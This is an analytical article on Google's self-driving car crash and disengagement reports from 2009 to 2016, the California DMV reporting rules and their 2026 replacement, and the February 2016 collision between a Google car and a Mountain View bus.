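# Google's self-driving car crash and disengagement reports, and the 2016 bus collision

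## How Google came to publish its crashes, 2009 to 2015

Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2009 and ran the project until it became the company Waymo in December 2016. In the last year and a half of that period, Google published monthly reports listing the cars' crashes and filed a report with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) on how often a human had to take over from the software. On 14 February 2016, one of the cars struck a city bus in Mountain View, California, while driving itself, and Google accepted part of the blame for a crash for the first time. Until then, it had maintained that the self-driving car was never the cause. Google based that claim on its own accounts of the crashes, which it had mostly kept private before the spring of 2015.

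Every car carried a test driver, a trained employee who sat behind the wheel ready to take over. Google (2015) defined two driving modes in its first monthly report. In autonomous mode the software drives and the test driver does not touch the controls, while in manual mode the test driver drives. By 3 June 2015 the fleet had covered 1,011,338 miles in autonomous mode and 796,250 in manual mode, so humans had driven about 44% of the 1.8 million miles that Google reported alongside its crash count.

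### California's rules and Google's objections

California passed a law on autonomous vehicles in 2012, and the DMV's testing rules under it took effect on 16 September 2014, according to the California Code of Regulations. Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprints the original text. To test a car, a company needed a permit, proof that it could pay $5 million in damages, and a certified test driver in the driver's seat, either driving or actively monitoring the car. Permit holders also had two reporting duties.

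After a crash, the company had 10 days to send the DMV a form, the OL 316, naming the people involved and describing in full how the accident happened. The company had to report any accident on a public road that arose from the car's operation, involved the car "in any manner", and caused injury, death or property damage, however minor. This applied whether a person or the software was driving, because the rules define an autonomous vehicle by its equipment, even when that equipment is switched off.

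Companies also had to report disengagements, or switches from autonomous to manual mode, if the car detected a failure in its own technology (a failure disengagement) or if safety required the test driver to take over at once (a safe-operation disengagement). They did not have to report a driver taking back the wheel at the end of an uneventful test run. The annual report, due by 1 January, had to include monthly totals, the type of road, the cause, the miles driven in autonomous mode and how long the driver took to respond to an alert. Since the first report covered the period from the date of the permit to 30 November of the following year, Google's was not due until January 2016.

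Google had tried to narrow both reporting duties. In 2014 Ron Medford, the project's director of safety, wrote to the DMV about the rules. He wanted it "to limit required reporting to accidents involving vehicles operated in autonomous mode", according to Jalopnik's *Google Wanted To Keep Secrets About Its Self-Driving Cars*. He also objected to the disengagement reports, though accounts differ on how far he went. Jalopnik reports that he asked the DMV to remove the passage, while Popular Science's *Google vs The DMV* reports that he asked it to exempt handovers that went as expected. The letter came to light through the journalist Mark Harris, who told Knight Science Journalism, a programme at MIT, that he had bypassed Google's press office by filing public-records requests with the state agencies it dealt with.

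Medford argued that most disengagements during testing were benign, so their number was a poor measure of safety, and that it could rise simply because engineers were adding new features. If outsiders treated each one as a penalty, he said, "test drivers may feel pressure to reduce the number of disengagements", which would make testing more dangerous. He also said that the reports would burden both the companies and the DMV, which lacked the engineers to interpret them, and that publishing commercially sensitive data "could cause great financial harm to Google". Chrysler, General Motors, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz also questioned parts of the disclosure rules, but the DMV kept both duties.

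Medford's argument about disengagements has held up fairly well. The California DMV supported replacing disengagement reports in its statement of reasons for rules it proposed in 2025, and complained of the overreporting of "routine, non-safety deactivations". His request about manual-mode crashes is harder to defend. A test driver who grabs the wheel an instant before impact puts the car in manual mode, and Medford's wording could have let a company leave that crash out of its reports. Google had such a crash five months after the rules took effect.

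### The disclosures of May and June 2015

At first, the public could not see the crash reports that Google now had to file. Consumer Watchdog, a non-profit group and longtime critic of Google, asked the DMV for its correspondence with the company and learned from the reply that a crash report existed, but the DMV would not release it. In a letter to Google's chief executive and chairman on 4 May 2015, Consumer Watchdog (2015) quoted the DMV's explanation that state law makes required accident reports confidential, and called on Google to publish the report itself.

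A week later, on 11 May, the Associated Press (AP) reported that four of the nearly 50 self-driving cars licensed for testing in California had crashed since September. Three were Google's and one belonged to the parts supplier Delphi. An anonymous source familiar with the reports told AP that two of the four cars were in autonomous mode and that all four crashes happened at under 10 miles per hour. The AP story, which appears in KQED's *California's Self-Driving Future Starts Off With a Few Fender-Benders*, also said that at a press briefing in 2014 the project's leader had acknowledged three earlier crashes, though Google's later list has seven up to that point.

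Chris Urmson, the project's director, published a fuller count the same day in a post on the technology site Backchannel. He wrote that the cars had been in 11 minor crashes over 1.7 million miles, with "light damage, no injuries", and that other drivers had hit them from behind seven times (Pritchard, 2015, *Google acknowledges 11 accidents with its self-driving cars*). "Not once was the self-driving car the cause of the accident," he wrote. He did not list dates and places. *California reveals details of self-driving car accidents* (Pritchard, 2015) reports that eight of the 11 crashes predated the reporting rule and that the DMV learned of those eight only in April, in a conference call with Google.

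Consumer Watchdog's John Simpson demanded the original reports at Google's annual shareholder meeting on 3 June. The Los Angeles Times' *Google founder defends accident records of self-driving cars* (2015) describes a sometimes testy exchange. Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who oversaw the project, defended withholding the reports to protect other motorists' privacy. He said Google might give more detail, "but you are not going to learn anymore". He also disclosed a twelfth crash, from the week before.

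Two days later Google published its first monthly report, with a short account of all 12 crashes. Geier (2015), in *Google will now tell everyone when its driverless cars are in a crash*, notes that Google had announced the plan in May. So despite the timing, Google was plausibly responding to AP's story and the questions that preceded it, rather than conceding to Simpson.

AP had meanwhile challenged the DMV's refusal to release the forms, arguing that the agency was misapplying the confidentiality law. On 18 June the DMV relented and released six reports, five from Google and one from Delphi, with drivers' names and other personal details blacked out. Brin had been largely right about their contents, and Pritchard found little new in them beyond the exact times and the makes of the other cars. Outsiders could now check Google's summaries against forms the company was legally required to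 file, but Google had written both, and the Delphi crash was the only one the police confirmed investigating. By October the DMV was posting the forms itself; Fortune (2015) counted nine, eight of them Google's.

### The monthly report and its 12 crashes

Google wrote the monthly reports for the general public. The first one, for May 2015, opens with the size of the fleet (23 Lexus SUVs on public streets and nine prototypes on closed tracks) and the miles driven in each mode. It then illustrates two scenes from the road. In one, the software holds the car at a green light to let an ambulance through; in the other, it stops the car for a cyclist riding against traffic at night. The report ends with the crashes and a reading list of press articles. It has no example of the software making a mistake and no count of disengagements. Only this issue includes the whole history of crashes; Google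 promised to list each month's new ones from then on.

| Date | Mode at impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Manual | A vehicle hit Google's Prius from behind at a traffic light |
| August 2011 | Manual | An employee on an errand drove Google's Prius into a vehicle stopped in traffic |
| October 2012 | Autonomous | A vehicle hit Google's Prius from behind at a traffic light |
| December 2012 | Manual | A vehicle hit Google's Lexus from behind on Highway 101, at 20 to 25 mph |
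| March 2013 | Autonomous | A vehicle veered into the side of the Lexus, which was doing 63 mph on a highway |
| October 2013 | Manual | A vehicle hit the Lexus from behind as it slowed for an intersection |
| March 2014 | Autonomous | In a chain collision, the vehicle behind hit the Lexus in stopped traffic |
| July 2014 | Manual | A vehicle hit the Lexus from behind as it waited to turn right |
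| February 2015 | Manual, after a last-moment takeover | A car rolled through a stop sign and hit the right rear of the Lexus |
| April 2015 | Autonomous | The vehicle behind hit the Lexus at about 5 mph during a right turn on red |
| April 2015 | Autonomous | A passing car's mirror brushed a sensor at a red light, without damage |
| May 2015 | Autonomous | A vehicle hit the Lexus from behind at about 1 mph at a red light |

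Six crashes happened in autonomous mode and five in manual mode. The remaining one, in February 2015, could be counted as either. The software was driving along El Camino Real when it detected a car about to run a stop sign and began to brake. The test driver reacted to the braking by taking control just before the other car struck. Google's summary lists the car as being in manual mode, so the Associated Press, in *Google releases more details on self-driving car accidents* (2015), counted six crashes in each mode. For judging the software, the crash arguably belongs with the autonomous ones, since the software had done nearly all the driving that led up to it. In a March 2013 crash, the test driver took control at the moment of impact, perhaps a second later in the sequence than in the 2015 crash, and Google classed that one as autonomous.

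Google's car was hit from behind in eight of the 12 crashes, four times in autonomous mode and four in manual mode. In seven of those eight, it was stopped or moving at no more than 2 mph. From Google's descriptions, it is hard to see how any driver, human or software, could have prevented most of them. The even split doesn't suggest that cars in autonomous mode were more likely to be hit from behind, but eight cases are far too few to rule it out.

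In August 2011 a Google employee in a Google test car caused a crash, an exception to Google's account of itself as the injured party. The statement that "not once was the self-driving car the cause" is therefore true only if "self-driving car" means the software. The crash became known at the time because the car blog Jalopnik published a photograph. Sarno (2011), *With human behind wheel, Google's self-driving car crashes*, reported Google's reply that a person had been driving and that its cars had covered 160,000 miles autonomously "without incident". A woman who said she had witnessed the crash told NBC Bay Area's *Google Blames Human for Robot Car Crash* that the Prius had set off a chain of collisions among five cars. Google's spokesman did not know how many cars were involved. The 2015 list mentions one struck vehicle, but the crash was quite possibly larger than that suggests.

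### The first reported injuries

On 1 July 2015 a Google Lexus was travelling in autonomous mode at about 15 mph behind two other cars towards a green light in Mountain View. Traffic on the far side of the intersection was not moving, so the first car stopped before the intersection, and the second car and the Lexus stopped too. About a second later a fourth car ran into the Lexus at 17 mph. The Lexus's sensors showed that the fourth car had not braked. The three Google employees on board had minor whiplash, and the other driver complained of neck and back pain. The Associated Press' *Google self-driving car involved in first injury accident* took this sequence of events from the form Google had filed with the DMV.

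AP called this the fourteenth crash, but the first list had 12 and VentureBeat reported two more for June, which makes this the fifteenth. AP's count may leave out the August 2011 crash, in which Google's car hit another car during an errand.

Urmson wrote that his cars "are being hit surprisingly often" and that the theme was "human error and inattention". His team took the rear-end crashes as a signal that the cars were starting to compare favourably with human drivers. The July crash gives this view some support, because two human drivers ahead had stopped for the same reason as the software. But the law usually faults the driver behind, even when the car in front braked for no good reason, so a test car can be blameless in a rear-end crash even if its software braked in a way that surprised people. The one-paragraph summaries seldom give enough detail to tell whether it did.

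### Incidents missing from the list

In 2018 *The New Yorker* published Charles Duhigg's investigation of Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had led hardware development on the Google project. Former Google executives told Duhigg of "more than a dozen accidents, at least three of which were serious", as quoted in Salon's *Google engineer triggered self-driving car accident that went unreported*. Google listed eight crashes from before the reporting duty began and called all of them minor. The two counts may not cover the same events, since the executives were speaking from memory, most of them anonymously, and may have included events in which no Google car touched anything.

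In one of the serious cases, an early test car nicknamed "kitt" braked suddenly because it could not tell a yellow light from a red one, and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Two Google employees later sought medical treatment, and the car was so badly damaged that Google retired it. Duhigg's account, as Salon quotes it, gives no date. The nearest match on Google's list is from October 2012, when a vehicle rear-ended a Prius in autonomous mode at a traffic light. According to that entry, the Prius had already stopped, and the crash caused "some damage" but no injuries reported at the scene. Either this is the same crash and the summary omits the software's mistake, the later treatment and the loss of the car, or it is a different crash and the list is incomplete. A Google spokesperson told Duhigg that the company had submitted a report on the kitt collision and that "every person involved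 left the scene on their own accord", which would be compatible with either possibility.

The other case is a freeway incident in 2011. *Freeway Spinouts and Injuries* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) reprints Duhigg's description of it. Levandowski had changed the software so he could take the cars on routes the project had ruled out. When Isaac Taylor, a Google executive, objected, Levandowski took him for a ride in a self-driving Prius to win the argument. As the Prius passed an on-ramp, it boxed in a Toyota Camry trying to merge. A human driver would have slowed to let the Camry in, but the software was not prepared for the situation, and the two cars sped on side by side. The Camry's driver swerved onto the right shoulder, then back to the left, and spun across the freeway into the median. Levandowski, in the driver's seat, swerved hard to miss it, and Taylor injured his spine so badly that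 he eventually needed several operations. The two men did not go back to check on the other driver. According to Duhigg, nobody told the police that the software had played a part.

Google's spokesperson called the incident "an unfortunate single-car accident in which another car failed to yield to traffic". That description could also explain why the incident is not on the 2015 list, where every entry involves contact between a Google car and another vehicle. The Prius touched nothing, so on this reading the Camry was the only car in the accident. Duhigg's informants said instead that the Prius's software helped cause the crash and then drove the car away. Google declined to show him the video or give the date and place of the incident, so outsiders cannot determine which account is right. A former senior executive told him that cars had driven erratically "lots of times" and caused something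 to happen without hitting anyone.

No reporting rule for test cars existed in 2011. California drivers had to report any accident with more than $750 of damage to the DMV, but when Pritchard asked in 2015 whether Google had done so for its eight early crashes, a spokeswoman could not say. She had no damage estimates either, because Google repaired its cars in-house. The 2014 rule might well have covered the Camry crash, since its wording requires injury or damage but not contact. If the software was still driving when Levandowski took the wheel and swerved, that would have counted as a safe-operation disengagement, one of the events that Medford had asked the DMV not to collect in full.

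## The first disengagement report, January 2016

The disengagement reports that Medford had tried to narrow gave outsiders their first look at mistakes that Google's test drivers had caught in time. Google's first report is dated December 2015 and became public on 12 January 2016. It covers 24 September 2014 to 30 November 2015, when the cars drove 424,331 miles in autonomous mode on California's public roads. Google counted 341 reportable disengagements.

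Those miles were about a third of the 1.3 million that the cars had driven in autonomous mode since 2009. Urmson told the Guardian, in an interview reprinted in Consumer Watchdog's *Google Reports Self-Driving Car Mistakes*, that Google would not release older data because the DMV required only this period and anything earlier was "just outdated". That is a fair point about the software, which had changed a great deal, but the cutoff also left out the early years that Duhigg later investigated.

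### Which disengagements counted

Google's cars left autonomous mode far more often than the 341 times it reported. Waymo (2016), the report for the following year, put the number of these switches at "many thousands" a year and described most as routine. Test drivers took over to smooth the ride or keep traffic flowing, and the software handed back control in many situations where nothing had failed. When the DMV adopted its reporting rule, it said it did not want companies "reporting each common or routine disengagement".

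Google was entitled to leave routine takeovers out of the report. Deciding which takeovers had been necessary for safety was harder, because Google told its drivers to take the wheel whenever they had any doubt. A driver's intervention was therefore weak evidence that safety required it, so Google's engineers judged afterwards whether it had been necessary.

Of the 341 disengagements, 272 were failure disengagements, which the car started itself. The computer ran thousands of checks on itself every second. It typically gave up control when the main and backup driving systems lost contact with each other (such as from a broken wire), when the readings for acceleration or position looked wrong, or when it found an anomaly in the steering or brakes. A red light and a chime then told the driver to take over. Korosec (2016) reports in *Humans Saved Google's Self-Driving Cars From 13 Accidents*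 that drivers took control in 0.84 seconds on average. That figure doesn't include any further time they needed to understand the traffic and steer out of trouble, and these were trained employees who knew such alerts might come.

A car may have been driving perfectly well until the fault that led to a failure disengagement, and was not necessarily about to hit something. For a car with nobody at the wheel, the more important question is whether it could still have pulled over safely, which a count of failures can't show. *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* (Harris, 2017) reports that the law professor Bryant Walker Smith asked this question about Waymo's figures a year later.

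Google also gave a cause for every disengagement. It attributed 119 to perception errors (the car misread its surroundings), 80 to software faults and 55 to unwanted manoeuvres by the car. Only eight came from wrong predictions of what other road users would do, the kind of error that contributed to the bus collision a month after the report came out. Most of the remaining 79 were due to hardware faults or reckless behaviour by others. These categories are very broad. A perception error could mean that the car missed a pedestrian or that it detected an obstacle that wasn't there.

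### Replaying the takeovers in a simulator

The other 69 were safe-operation disengagements, in which the test driver had stepped in. To find out what would have happened if the driver had not, Google replayed them in a simulator its engineers had built.

According to Waymo, when a driver took over, the car automatically stored the circumstances leading up to that moment and flagged them for review, and the driver added comments. Engineers then reran the event in a simulator without the driver's intervention to predict what the car would have done and where nearby cyclists, pedestrians and other vehicles would have gone. The simulator could also produce thousands of variations in which everyone moved at slightly different times, speeds and angles. If the software had made a mistake, engineers changed it, tested the new version over many simulated miles and then on the road, and installed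 it in the whole fleet.

According to Harris, the journalist who had obtained Medford's letter, Waymo reported a driver takeover only if the replay showed that the car would otherwise have done something unsafe. Google then used the replay to sort the 69 reported takeovers by outcome.

In 56 of them, the simulated car probably made no contact with anything, but Google found behaviour that could cause a contact in another situation. Its examples involved perceiving traffic lights, yielding to pedestrians and cyclists, and breaking traffic laws. This group presumably includes cases where the car would have run a red light at an empty junction.

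The remaining 13 were simulated contacts, in which the car would have hit something. Google attributed ten to its own car, including two that involved traffic cones, while the other three began with another driver's reckless behaviour. Google defined a simulated contact as a case where "a human driver could have taken a reasonable action to avoid the contact" and the car would not have done so. The software therefore did worse than a reasonable human in all 13, including the three that began with another driver.

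Google published tables of counts, causes and types of road, but no video or sensor data, so nobody outside the company could examine the thousands of takeovers it had set aside or test whether the simulator was right about the 69 it reported. The simulator's results depended heavily on its assumptions about how other people would react. If a simulated cyclist braked in time, the event would be classed as harmless, even though a real cyclist might not have braked. A simulator that made other road users too passive would instead produce contacts that real people would have avoided.

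Consumer Watchdog asked Google to release any video and the technical data from just before each disengagement. Templeton (2017), in *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports*, favoured making every company report the events that would have caused accidents, but noted that this requires a good simulator, which the law can hardly require everyone to have. He saw more promise in new federal guidelines calling for companies to share their sensor logs, because independent parties could then compare incidents and perhaps simulate them.

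### Changes in the rates over 15 months

The table below shows quarterly rates calculated from Google's monthly tables, rounded to the nearest ten miles. The first row includes the last week of September 2014, and the last row covers only two months.

| Period | Autonomous miles | Failure disengagements | Miles per failure | Safe-operation disengagements | Miles per safe-operation disengagement |
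|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late September to December 2014 | 53,428 | 68 | 790 | 17 | 3,140 |
| January to March 2015 | 59,141 | 86 | 690 | 11 | 5,380 |
| April to June 2015 | 111,991 | 63 | 1,780 | 12 | 9,330 |
| July to September 2015 | 109,352 | 38 | 2,880 | 14 | 7,810 |
| October and November 2015 | 90,419 | 17 | 5,320 | 15 | 6,030 |

Google highlighted the distance driven between failures, which rose from 785 miles to 5,318, nearly a sevenfold gain. After a dip in early 2015, it grew every quarter. Google labelled the first figure "fourth quarter" although it included September. September had no failures, so including it raised the starting figure from about 720 miles and made the gain look slightly smaller. The gain is too large and too steady to be chance. It could reflect more reliable hardware and software, or partly a change in how readily the car signalled a fault, which the tables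 don't show.

Safe-operation disengagements are a closer measure of what most people mean by good driving, and they did not improve steadily. The distance driven between them tripled by the spring of 2015, then shrank for two quarters in a row. There were only 11 to 15 events a quarter in 2015, so neither the rise nor the fall within that year means much. The cars did clearly better in 2015 as a whole, at about 7,130 miles per event, than in late 2014.

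Urmson said the rates could get worse for a while even as the technology improved, because Google kept adding capabilities and sending the cars into harder situations. That is plausible, and Medford had made a similar argument. But it makes the rates hard to use as evidence, because the company can present any fall in disengagements as progress and attribute any rise to more ambitious testing. Breaking the rates down by driving difficulty would have helped to separate the effects of better technology and harder driving.

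The rate of simulated contacts improved the most. Eight of the 13 happened in the 53,000 miles driven in 2014, or one every 6,700 miles, and five in the 371,000 miles driven in 2015, or one every 74,000. Google also pointed to a stretch of more than 230,000 miles without any. That stretch ran from a simulated contact in April 2015 to the first of two in November, and it was the longest gap in the record. If the five contacts of 2015 had fallen at random over the year's miles, a gap that long would have appeared about one time in 20. The cars probably did drive better that summer, but the November rate of one contact every 22,000 miles is a reason not to assume that the improvement would last.

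For 2016, Waymo reported 124 disengagements over 635,868 miles, a quarter of the rate in the first report. Failures fell from 0.64 to 0.07 per thousand miles, but safe-operation disengagements fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. Harris adds that nine of the 124 were simulated contacts, down from 13 in the first report. Most of that drop is due to the poor months of late 2014, which the first report included. The 2016 rate of simulated contacts, one every 71,000 miles, was about the same as in 2015.

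### The argument over steering wheels

Google published its report during a dispute over rules for the public use of self-driving cars. In December 2015 the California DMV had proposed requiring a licensed driver behind a steering wheel, ready to take over. Google, which wanted to sell a car with no steering wheel or pedals, said it was "gravely disappointed". Gavin Newsom, the state's lieutenant governor, sided with Google and warned that the rules might drive the industry to other states.

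John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog took the report as proof that Google's cars needed a driver behind the wheel. In *Google's Own Robot Car "Disengagement" Report Shows Need For Driver Behind Wheel* (2016), he asked how Google could propose "a car with no steering wheel, brakes or driver" when the technology had failed 272 times and test drivers had felt compelled to intervene 69 times.

Google had anticipated the criticism in its report. Government Technology's *Self-Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers Thousands of Times* summarises its position: the goal of testing was to learn as much as possible about the software, so Google made the cars hand over control readily and did not try to minimise disengagements. This is a good reason not to treat the total of 341 as a score. It doesn't account for the 13 simulated contacts, because a driver's taking over early cannot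 make the simulated car hit something it would otherwise have missed.

Urmson agreed that the report showed the value of a safety driver during testing. But he said ordinary American drivers were "effectively untrained", and that it was unrealistic to expect them to watch vigilantly over a system that worked this well. Simpson's case depends on ordinary owners matching Google's test drivers, who were paid to stay alert and took over in under a second, but an owner who had ridden for months without incident might well be looking at a phone.

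Simpson was right that the cars of 2015 still needed a human, and Urmson had good reason to doubt that a steering wheel would make an ordinary passenger a reliable backup driver. California eventually allowed cars with nobody in the driver's seat, but in stages. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must now test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, and then another 50,000 without one, before it can apply to offer the car for public use.

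### Why the companies' counts do not compare

Six other companies had to file reports for the same period. Government Technology lists their totals, from which the last column follows.

| Company | Disengagements | Autonomous miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 341 | 424,331 | 1,244 |
| Volkswagen | 260 | 14,945 | 57 |
| Delphi | 405 | 16,662 | 41 |
| Nissan | 106 | 1,485 | 14 |
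| Bosch | 625 | 935 | 1.5 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 967 | 1,337 | 1.4 |
| Tesla | 0 | Not stated | – |

Google had driven about 92% of all the reported miles, and on these figures its cars went 22 times as far as Volkswagen's between disengagements. Google was very probably ahead, but the ratio is a poor measure of its lead. If Google had also reported 5,000 of its routine disengagements, its average would have dropped to about 80 miles per disengagement, close to Volkswagen's, with no change in how the cars drove. The comparison therefore depends on whether Volkswagen filtered its takeovers as strictly as Google did, which can't be determined from the totals.

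Tesla reported zero disengagements, the lowest count of any company, but gave no mileage. Harris remarks that either Tesla had done no public testing in California or its cars were flawless. A year later Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles, nearly all from four cars over one long weekend, possibly during the filming of a promotional video. Tesla did much of its testing on tracks and in other states, where California's reporting duty did not apply. The duty also did not cover the miles customers drove using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

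Nissan drove 1,485 miles, less than Google's cars drove in an average two days. In a sample that small, a single difficult route or unfinished feature could account for most of the disengagements. Walker Smith suggested to Harris that companies with few miles and many disengagements were occasionally using a car to gather data for one project, while Google was testing a car meant to drive everywhere in its area. Templeton points out that city streets with pedestrians are also much harder than highways.

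The companies interpreted the rule differently. Templeton found that Cruise, a San Francisco company that first reported for 2016, listed mostly "planned" disengagements, which he thought did not belong in the reports, and left out the unplanned ones that did. Companies also differ on how doubtful a safety driver should be before taking over. A company could improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer, which is the danger Medford had described.

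### The end of disengagement reporting in 2026

The California DMV later reached a similar view and removed disengagement reporting because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). The companies had collectively opposed expanding the reports, arguing that other measures were more directly linked to safety. The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026, according to the DMV's list of regulations.

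Companies that test with a driver now report system failures instead of disengagements. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines these as malfunctions that prevent the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including those that only degrade its performance. A company must report every time a test driver takes over in response to one. This duty began on 26 August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect. The monthly reports give the time and coordinates of each event and explain its cause in language that a non-technical person can understand. The DMV can also demand sensor data and camera footage from the 30 seconds before an event. This is much of what Consumer Watchdog had asked Google to publish, but the rule gives it to the DMV and not to the public.

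Companies must report these failures "irrespective of the results of simulations," so they can no longer omit one because their own simulator found no danger. But the new requirement may miss some of the most important events in Google's first report. Most of the 272 failure disengagements would fit the definition, but the 69 safe-operation ones might not, because software that wrongly predicts another driver's actions with high confidence has not obviously malfunctioned. The list of permitted causes includes the actions of other road users, which suggests a wider reading, but much will depend on how the DMV applies the definition.

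When the DMV explained the change, it wrote that the old rule had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". By that description, Google should have reported thousands of disengagements that it left out. But the wording of the 2014 rule and the DMV's explanation at the time support Google's narrower reading. The DMV may have been describing what some companies sent it over the years rather than what it had asked for.

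## The collision with a bus on 14 February 2016

At about 3:20 p.m. on Sunday 14 February 2016, a month after Google's first disengagement report became public, a Google Lexus in autonomous mode drove into the side of a city bus in Mountain View. The car had made a mistake that the test driver did not catch. The crash injured nobody, but it was the first for which Google accepted part of the blame. The bus carried cameras and belonged to a public agency, the Santa Clara Valley Transportation Authority (VTA), so outsiders could check Google's account against evidence the company did not control.

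### From the kerb to the bus

Google sent its crash report to the DMV on 23 February, a day before the deadline, and the DMV posted it on 29 February. *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016) reprints the crash description, which Urmson signed.

The Lexus was heading east on El Camino Real in the far right lane and signalled a right turn onto Castro Street. The lane was wide enough for two streams of traffic, so the car moved to the right-hand side to pass the vehicles waiting at the red light to go straight on. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way, and it stopped. When the light turned green, the Lexus let a few cars pass on its left, then began to move back towards the centre of the lane to get round the sandbags. A bus was approaching from behind. The test driver saw it in the left mirror and expected it to slow or stop. About three seconds later the Lexus,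 still driving itself at less than 2 mph, hit the side of the bus, which was travelling at about 15 mph.

*Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (Pritchard, 2016) describes photographs of the obstacle: two small black sandbags, one on either side of a drain at the kerb.

A few months earlier, the car would probably not have been at the kerb. Google had originally programmed its cars to keep their lane position when turning, according to a talk by Urmson summarised in Business Insider's *Google's self-driving car hit a bus*. Google wrote in its February monthly report that it had begun "several weeks ago" to teach them to hug the right side of a wide lane. *Google Self-Driving Car Hits Public Bus Near Mountain View Headquarters*, a newspaper article reprinted by Consumer Watchdog, quotes Google's reasons. A turning car often has to wait for pedestrians while traffic builds up behind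 it, so human drivers pull over to let the others pass. Google wanted its cars to respect "the spirit of the road" as well as the traffic code.

A car that waits in the middle of the lane holds up the bus behind it, which is annoying but fairly safe, whereas one that pulls over may have to merge back into moving traffic. Templeton pointed out in *Google's crash is a very positive sign*, a post on his blog 4brad, that the law doesn't envisage this kind of split lane or the merge that follows, and doesn't require other drivers to slow down and let a car in. The software therefore had to rely on a guess about what the bus driver would do.

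### The last three seconds

At 15 mph a bus travels 22 feet a second, or 66 feet in three seconds. At 2 mph a car travels at most 9 feet in the same time. The bus driver was less than 66 feet from the Lexus at the start of those three seconds, because the Lexus did not hit the front of the bus. VTA said it struck the "pivoting joint" in the middle, where the two halves of an articulated bus meet (Insurance Journal, *Google Takes Partial Blame After Self-Driving Car Hit Bus*, 2016). Such buses are usually about 60 feet long, so the joint is roughly 30 feet behind the front bumper. The table below uses that estimate and assumes that neither vehicle changed speed.

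| Time before contact | Position of the front of the bus | Distance left for the car, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 36 feet short of the point of impact | 9 feet |
| 2 seconds | 14 feet short | 6 feet |
| 1 second | 8 feet past | 3 feet |
| Contact | 30 feet past | 0 feet |

On these figures, the front of the bus passed the point of impact more than a second before the Lexus got there. By then the bus was plainly not yielding, and a car moving at 2 mph can stop within a foot or two. If the Lexus first touched the bus further forward, there was less warning, but probably still some.

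Google explained why the Lexus started to move, but not why it kept going once the bus failed to slow, which Templeton also found unclear. The closest thing to an explanation is Urmson's remark, quoted in Pritchard's *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* (2016), that "we started to pull out, there was some momentum involved". Momentum is a weak explanation because the car was moving slower than walking pace.

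The bus driver had less chance to prevent the crash than the test driver. A driver who needed a second and a half to react to the Lexus pulling out would have travelled 33 of the 36 feet before touching the brake. The Lexus could stop in very little distance, but no alarm sounded, so the test driver had to notice that the bus was not going to yield.

### What Google admitted

Google released the crash section of its February report early, on the day the DMV posted the form. Google wrote that the car had detected the bus but "predicted that it would yield to us because we were ahead of ...". The test driver had made the same prediction. Google imagined that the bus driver had assumed the Lexus would stay put, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Video shows Google self-driving car hitting bus in Silicon Valley*.

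Urmson gave a further reason on 11 March at South by Southwest, a technology and arts conference in Austin. He said the car had expected the bus to stop because it estimated that the bus did not have enough room to get through, while the bus driver thought there was plenty, according to CIO's *Google explains why its self-driving car crashed into that bus*. Both could have been right, because the bus may have had room to pass a stationary Lexus but not one moving left. The bus driver also had some reason to think the Lexus would stay where it was, because it had just waited while several cars went by. Templeton thought the driver had probably concluded that it was stuck.

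Google said it bore "some responsibility, because if our car hadn't moved there wouldn't have been a collision". There would also have been no collision if the bus had stopped, so Google was admitting only that the car was one cause of the crash, not that it drove worse than the bus driver. Google conceded that the software's prediction was wrong but did not accept sole fault. Urmson told Pritchard that responsibility was "not black and white" and that he believed the Lexus had started moving before the bus began to pass. A company spokesperson, however, told the newspaper whose article Consumer Watchdog reprinted that this was the first time the car was to blame.

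Motor Authority noted that Urmson did not acknowledge any problem with the sensors, which is consistent with his statement that the car detected and tracked the bus. If that statement is accurate, better sensors would not have prevented the crash, because the software had the bus's position but wrongly predicted what its driver would do.

Google also stressed that its test driver had expected the bus to yield, and that people misread each other like this every day. This is a fair defence of the decision to pull out, since a trained human watching the same bus made the same assumption. But it weakens the case for relying on the test driver as a safeguard, because a driver who shares the software's assumption is likely to notice the mistake too late.

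### The software change

Google replayed the crash and thousands of variations on it in its simulator, then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than smaller ones. At the conference, Urmson said that his team had "implemented 3,500 new tests" to prevent a repeat, as quoted in the Daily Mail's *Google admits its self driving car got it wrong* (2016). Korosec (2016), in *Google at SXSW*, reports about 3,500 hours of tests. The figure is more likely the number of tests, since the Daily Mail quotes Urmson directly and Motor Authority also reports 3,500 tests.

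The new expectation is sensible because a bus is heavy and its passengers may be standing, so its driver has good reason not to brake hard for a car pulling out from the kerb. But drivers of ordinary cars sometimes refuse to yield too, and a car that stops as soon as its prediction fails would be protected in both cases. Google said what its cars would now expect, but not whether they would also abandon a merge sooner.

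Urmson showed his audience another misjudgement of the same kind. Gizmodo's *What Google’s Self-Driving Car Team Learned From Hitting That Bus* describes how a Google car on a freeway tried to leave one car's blind spot but slowed too much and ended up in another's. Urmson said of the bus crash, "We're going to have worse days than that," but argued that the technology's net benefit to society would justify continuing.

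### The view from the bus

VTA gave the bus video to the Associated Press in March, in response to a public-records request. The footage, from eight cameras, shows the Lexus edging into the path of the bus. Passengers look up at a scraping, crunching sound. The bus driver opens his mouth in surprise, then gestures as if to ask why the car hit his bus.

Google's form listed damage to the left front fender, the left front wheel and a sensor. Pritchard reports that the impact crumpled the front left of the Lexus, flattened a tyre and tore off the radar, which wedged between the two halves of a passenger door and cracked a glass panel. VTA put the damage to the bus at $2,000 to $3,000, while Google would not disclose the cost of repairing its car. The form was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it that the Lexus had to be towed. Google's accounts also emphasised the car's low speed,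 which is a misleading guide to the force of the collision because most of that force came from the bus.

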